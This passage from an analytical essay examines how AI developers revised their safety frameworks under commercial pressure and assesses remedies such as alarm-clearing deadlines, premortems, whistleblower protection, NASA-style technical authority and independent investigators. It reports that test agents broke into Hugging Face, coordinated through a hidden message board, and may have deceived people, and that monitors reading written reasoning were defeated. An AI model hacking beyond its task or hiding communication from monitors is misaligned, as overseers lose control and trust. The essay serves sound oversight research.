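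Two weeks after that statement, Anthropic adopted the new policy, which no longer contained the entry-level threshold. The company could barely rule out that threshold, and it removed it just when it might have had to concede that a model had reached it. But Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding the threshold. The required security was already in place, so conceding would have required little more than a written case that the company had controlled the risks of misaligned models. Some of that case was covered in a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published on the same day as its judgment on the model.

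Anthropic had much more to gain from avoiding the next thresholds. Karnofsky thought that it could not build the safeguards they implied in time unless it paused, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. He wrote that the company's risk assessment already felt subject to "distortive pressure". According to Williams and Freund, the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed because doing so would trigger very costly measures.

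This testimony is unusual because an insider who ran the process says that the consequences of a conclusion were putting pressure on the judgment. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts this when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic relieved the pressure by removing those consequences. Its staff may now judge the danger more honestly, but their judgment no longer obliges the company to stop.

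### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. The second version, from April 2025, added an exception for competitors' actions. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to remain more protective than the competitor.

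Critics thought the clause would encourage a race to the bottom. OpenAI's conditions partly address this concern, because a company that follows them can't lower its standards in secret. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them, and two companies with such clauses could each cite the other as a reason to lower its standards.

The timing does little to explain the changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong, cheap model three months earlier. OpenAI published the new version shortly after a reporter asked about the departure of the official who had led its work on catastrophic risks, and it released o3 the next day. Any of these events might have affected the publication date without affecting the text, which must have taken longer to write.

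Google DeepMind had made a similar change in February 2025, in the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. It reasoned that one company's precautions protect society only if other companies take them too. The revision came two weeks after DeepSeek's release, but Google had already said in May 2024 that it aimed to have its framework in place by early 2025.

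Counting Anthropic's change of October 2024, three leading developers added provisions about competitors to their frameworks within about six months. This fits the drift prediction better than anything else in the texts. The three changes aren't independent evidence, though, because the companies read one another's policies and face the same rivals.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached opposite conclusions about persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking it as a catastrophic risk in April 2025 and said it would address it through its usage policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Both had access to much the same published research, so at least one of them was not simply following the evidence. Google DeepMind clearly made its framework stricter while competition was intense.

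In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company divided the work among existing teams and called this streamlining before a stock-market listing. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* notes that the reported change came days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, during a run of executive departures.

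If the report is right, the change followed both a safety incident and a commercial event, so its timing doesn't establish the cause. A company that had learned from the attack might be expected to strengthen such a team, but it might also move risk assessors into the groups that build models, where they would notice problems sooner. The published accounts don't show whether anyone who assesses the danger can still delay a release, which is the important question.

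### Decisions that went toward caution

Besides the safeguards for Opus 4, two decisions in August 2026 moved toward caution. In one, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models. The change followed the summer's cybersecurity incidents, as we would expect if the company were learning from them, and it was mildly embarrassing for a company preparing to sell shares. But the policy did not require a delay when the rating rose, so Anthropic gave up only some ability to reassure people about its models.

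OpenAI delayed Astra, and on August 18 it said it had preliminary evidence that the model "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A capability is Critical if it could lead to a new kind of severe harm, and the framework requires safeguards against such capabilities even during development. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, so the delay is the best evidence that a safety framework can withstand commercial pressure.

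This is still one case, and the delay lasted only weeks. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer in OpenAI's position might have held back a model capable of hacking even without a safety framework.

### How much the revisions can prove

The companies have mostly kept their thresholds when compliance meant spending money or waiting a few weeks, and have weakened their commitments when it might have meant a delay of months or years. Drift would produce this pattern, but so would sensible decision-making, since a more burdensome precaution needs stronger evidence of danger. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the estimated danger rose along with the burden, and the companies have not published such estimates.

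Nobody has applied Barkett's test systematically. In a fair version, readers would rate each change as stricter or looser without knowing its date or the company, then compare the ratings with a list of incidents and releases drawn up in advance. If each revision that followed a rival's release multiplied the odds of drift by 1.6, it would take about five independent revisions to multiply those odds by ten. Three companies may not provide five independent revisions, because they borrow one another's clauses.

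No developer has publicly declared that a model crossed a threshold requiring a pause of many months, so nobody knows whether developers would have kept their promise to stop. Anthropic changed its policy before it reached the levels that might have required a long pause, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses about competitors describe only what they might do.

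## Rules and institutions meant to counter these biases

Under a safety framework, the company judges whether it has reached a limit, and it can also rewrite that limit. Other remedies take some of this judgment away from the people who would lose most from a pause, or make those people judge before they know which answer they want. Hardly any of these remedies have been tested fairly at an AI company, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, banks, airlines and NASA.

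### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a test in which agents were probing the company's own network. After one of its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Engineers who are still unsure at the deadline no longer have to persuade anyone that the danger is real before pausing.

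According to Fortune, the monitoring system has up to 30 minutes of its own to raise the alert, so agents could keep working for an hour after it detects something. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face took roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, which is about 300 an hour. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

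The rule might have stopped the June test, because the responders had correctly traced the alert to agents using a hidden message board. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and someone could have dismissed this one as a false alarm by arguing that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking.

Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of dangerous episodes, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one episode in 1,000 is dangerous. Only about one alert in twelve is then real. With the costs assumed earlier, $50,000 to stop a test and $20 million for a breach, pausing at every alert is still worthwhile. It may not be for a large training run. If a pause cost $5 million, at least one alert in four would have to be real to justify pausing every time.

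People also respond less often to alarms that are usually false. In an experiment by James Bliss and colleagues (1995), about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimated in 2013 that 85 to 99% of medical device alarms needed no action from staff. It had received reports of 80 deaths linked to alarms over three and a half years. OpenAI's responders have less freedom than a nurse to ignore a severe alert, but they still decide what evidence shows that it is false, and after fifty false alarms they may accept very weak evidence.

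The rule can't help with activity that monitoring misses. OpenAI's monitors read the models' written reasoning, which, as Fortune noted, does not always accurately reflect their goals. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Stopping rules and new decision-makers

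*Deescalation Strategies* (1992), by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, compared several ways to reduce escalation of commitment to a failing decision. Students made investment decisions for a beer company, learned that the product they had backed was doing badly, and then decided how to spend more money. They put less into the failing product if they had first set minimum results below which they would change course. They also put less into it if they were told that others would judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out, or if a bad result was made less threatening.

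A developer could copy all three methods. Before a training run begins, it could write down which test results would stop the run. It could judge the project head by whether she tested the model properly, so that a pause would not count against her. It could also make clear that a canceled run would not end anyone's career.

But AI companies, unlike the students in the beer experiment, have months to find reasons for revising their targets, and several have loosened their limits as their models approached them. Even people who want firm limits tend to leave exceptions. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a developer work out how fast it could advance safely and promise not to go faster. The promise would lapse if keeping it put the developer behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". This exception is stricter than some existing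 ones because it requires evidence that the competitor is less cautious, though the developer would presumably judge that evidence.

Some field evidence supports changing the decision-maker. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. When senior managers left, the banks became more likely to set money aside for bad loans and to write them off. A new manager can admit that a loan was a mistake without admitting a mistake of her own. She may also want to declare losses early so that they look like her predecessor's fault, and the study can't fully separate the two motives.

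At Shoreham, a new chief executive kept trying to open the nuclear plant because abandoning it would still have cost the company billions. If a frontier developer let its board decide whether to continue a training run, the board might face similar financial pressure. It would also depend on briefings from the team that wanted to continue, so the change would reduce some escalation of commitment but add some structural secrecy.

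### Imagining that the plan has failed

Past success can make a team too sure of the next launch. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends holding a "premortem" before a project begins. The leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, then they take turns reading out their reasons. A worried engineer can raise a doubt without seeming disloyal, because everyone has the same assignment.

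A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when they treated it as certain. In a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, Klein cited the study as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. But its findings don't show that the extra reasons were correct.

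Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem more directly by giving 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticized it or listed its pros and cons. That is an improvement only if the plan deserved less confidence, which the experiment couldn't establish.

Research on related techniques gives better evidence that such exercises improve judgment. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions and found that they judged their own accuracy better after writing down reasons why their answers might be wrong. In the bargaining experiments by Babcock and colleagues, negotiators who listed the weaknesses of their own case deadlocked much less often. A release team could do a similar exercise in an afternoon.

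Premortems can become a ritual. A team that holds one before every release will soon learn which worries its members can raise to sound thoughtful without delaying anything. A company could check for this by counting how often a premortem led to a new test or a later launch date.

An organization that treats near misses as failures judges each event by what would probably have happened with worse luck. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not become safer after near misses without clear signs of danger, the kind this remedy is supposed to catch.

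The OpenAI outage that began on July 4 was serious because an intruder with administrator control caused it, but the visible harm was that a software service stopped working. Grading the event by what the intruder could have done next would have justified a stop longer than two days.

Treating near misses as accidents can fail in two ways. First, people will report fewer near misses if the reports count against their team. American aviation addresses this with a reporting system, run by NASA since 1976, that keeps names confidential and gives people who report some protection from penalties. Second, almost any anomaly could have led to disaster with enough bad luck, so a company that treated every one as an accident would struggle to finish a training run.

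### Protecting people who object

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. The New York Times reported this in September, based on emails it had seen, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the passage. This is the most direct evidence so far that OpenAI's release schedule affected how it treated a warning.

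Protected channels are for staff who stay silent because they fear the consequences. Such a channel would not have solved this problem by itself, since the employees spoke up and the right people heard them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter. The quarterly duty addresses structural secrecy, because directors can learn of a warning that executives ignored.

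The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something odd is less protected. The danger must also be catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Many useful warnings concern smaller problems, such as a test environment that leaks. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. In the European Union, existing whistleblower protections have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

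Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed only 17% of them. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards.

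This suggests that financial rewards may encourage more reporting than protection alone. But the industries compared also differ in other ways, and fraud leaves evidence in invoices and accounts, while an AI researcher usually has only a worrying interpretation of ambiguous evidence. Rewards could also encourage weak complaints, and if regulators received too many, they would start ignoring the channel, as nurses do with monitors that give frequent false alarms.

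### NASA's technical authority

Someone with the authority to stop work does not have to persuade the people running the schedule. After the *Columbia* disaster, the accident board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority that would be responsible for technical requirements and decide on all waivers to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

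NASA set up the independent technical authority that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had recommended, but reorganized it in 2006 under a new administrator, Michael Griffin. Engineers at the agency's field centers now held the authority, separately from the managers who ran the programs. This was less independent than the board had wanted, because the centers depend on the programs for much of their work, but it still gave engineers and safety staff a formal way to take disagreements to someone above a program manager.

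The arrangement was soon seriously tested at the review before a shuttle launch in July 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both went on record against flying. They were worried about foam on the fuel tank, the same kind of hazard that had destroyed *Columbia*. Griffin overruled them. He thought that waiting would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle retired, and that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the space station until a rescue. Neither Scolese nor O'Connor appealed, partly because the crew would have that refuge. The shuttle returned safely.

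The authority did not stop the launch, but the disagreement reached the person making the decision, which had not happened on the night before the *Challenger* launch. Griffin knew about the risk and gave his reasons under his own name, so if he was wrong, he had taken the risk knowingly. A company with similar rules could still take too much risk, but it would be less likely to do so unknowingly.

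The 22 shuttle missions NASA flew after *Columbia* without losing another crew are little evidence that the reform worked. Over the whole program, NASA lost one shuttle in every 68 flights, and at that rate it would have a 72% chance of flying 22 missions in a row safely.

In 2024, thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed while it was taking two astronauts to the space station. Boeing thought the capsule could bring them home safely, but NASA was not sure, so it sent the capsule back empty and had the astronauts return with SpaceX. This extended their stay from about eight days to more than nine months. The burden of proof fell on those who wanted to bring the crew home on Starliner. The capsule landed safely, so the caution may have been unnecessary, but NASA could not have known that beforehand, and it had an easy alternative.

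OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The power to approve a restart may matter more, since the company's mistake in July was to resume its tests too soon. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the people with these powers are free of responsibility for the schedule, as the *Columbia* board wanted. If they own shares in the company, they still have some financial interest in keeping to the schedule.

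### Investigators who don't work for the company

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could criticize the department's regulators. It can demand evidence, but it can't make rules or punish anyone, and federal law keeps its conclusions about an accident's cause out of damages suits. Companies and pilots therefore have less reason to fight its findings.

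In September 2019, while assisting foreign investigators with the 737 MAX crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board criticized the weak point in the case for letting the plane fly, which was Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond when the MCAS flight-control software misfired. The criticism came six months after the second crash because the board investigates what has already gone wrong. The board also relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help, a practice that RAND researchers warned could compromise its work when those companies face lawsuits.

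On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed similar investigations for AI. According to The Decoder, a thorough investigation should establish, among other things, whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, which parts of their training led to this behavior, and whether the developer's planned repairs would remove the cause. Investigators would need to interview staff, run the models themselves and search the training data, and might remove parts of that data to see whether the behavior changed. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner.

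The August investigation at OpenAI, in which METR took part, fell well short of this, mainly because it left out how the company handled the warnings, the part most useful for studying organizational bias. OpenAI set the terms because no law required it to admit outside investigators. An investigator who depends on invitations has to consider whether they will be invited back, even if the company pays nothing, and a developer could also choose whichever investigator was easiest to work with.

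Changing who chooses and pays auditors can make a large difference. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which some plants received randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and their plants cut pollution. Few remedies for this kind of bias have evidence this strong, though measuring emissions is much easier than judging whether an AI model is dangerous.

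### Amodei's proposals

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for a law on frontier AI. He wants risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period before stronger models help build their successors, and government power to slow or block dangerous work. He has not accepted a general pause and calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, so staff can't tell how close the company is to stopping.

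**Evaluators inside companies.** Outside testers have usually seen only a finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. It argues that evaluators need to see how a company uses its models internally and how it responds to worrying behavior. Apollo has a stake in the idea because it hopes to become one of these evaluators, but its point about timing is correct.

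Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its systems in October (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Under the older arrangement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's own report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but a veto can influence what reviewers write even if the company never uses it.

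Evaluators who are present from the start may also reduce motivated reasoning. People in Tetlock's experiments judged evidence more fairly when they knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed later research and concluded that this works best when people don't know what their audience wants to hear. AI companies know METR's views fairly well, so some staff may learn to write what they think METR wants to hear instead of thinking harder.

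Evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to share its assumptions, as some FAA officials seem to have done with Boeing's. They also give thieves another way into the company. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive.

**Government power to block.** Amodei would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a frontier model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but expects people to dispute the government's judgments, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their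 own.

The effect of a safety rule depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash but said it lacked the data to justify doing so. An agency that has to show that an AI model is unacceptably dangerous will often lack the data too. If the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, unclear evidence leads to caution, but the agency may then block harmless models for months. A government that fears losing a race with China also has its own reasons to overlook danger.

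Amodei would leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. In the decision rule, liability lowers the threshold, because a company that expects to pay for more of the harm has reason to stop at a lower chance of danger. Liability has much less effect on a company that underestimates that chance, and no company could pay for the worst disasters.

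Amodei suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer would not use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Unlike most remedies, this one takes effect without anyone having to recognize a danger, so motivated reasoning about the probability of harm has less influence. Such reasoning can still affect which models count as significantly stronger, and developers would decide that under the same pressure as their other threshold judgments unless an outside body decided it for them.

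Anthropic has said it will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier". Its CEO, Dario Amodei, also revealed that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay suggests that the company can slow down without a disaster forcing it to. However, outsiders have only Amodei's word for the reasons, and he announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

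Lifland's forecasting model suggests these measures would delay AI progress only slightly. If every improvement from January 2027 onward triggered a wait of 60 to 90 days, full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would come three and a half to five months later. Using the 14-day wait throughout would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continued during the delay, although Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. These are all middle values from very wide ranges. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

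Häggström is right if the problem is the speed of progress itself, but a short wait is more useful if nobody looks at the evidence in time. In July, a fourteen-day wait would have given OpenAI time to ask, before the tests resumed, why an intruder had taken over one of its services.

But a fixed wait delays safe and dangerous models alike, so it is worthwhile only if enough of them are dangerous. It also prevents very little harm unless someone tests the model during the wait and has the power to extend it. Amodei would let a government agency extend it substantially, and the embedded evaluators could do some of the testing, so the waiting period depends on his other proposals more than they depend on it.
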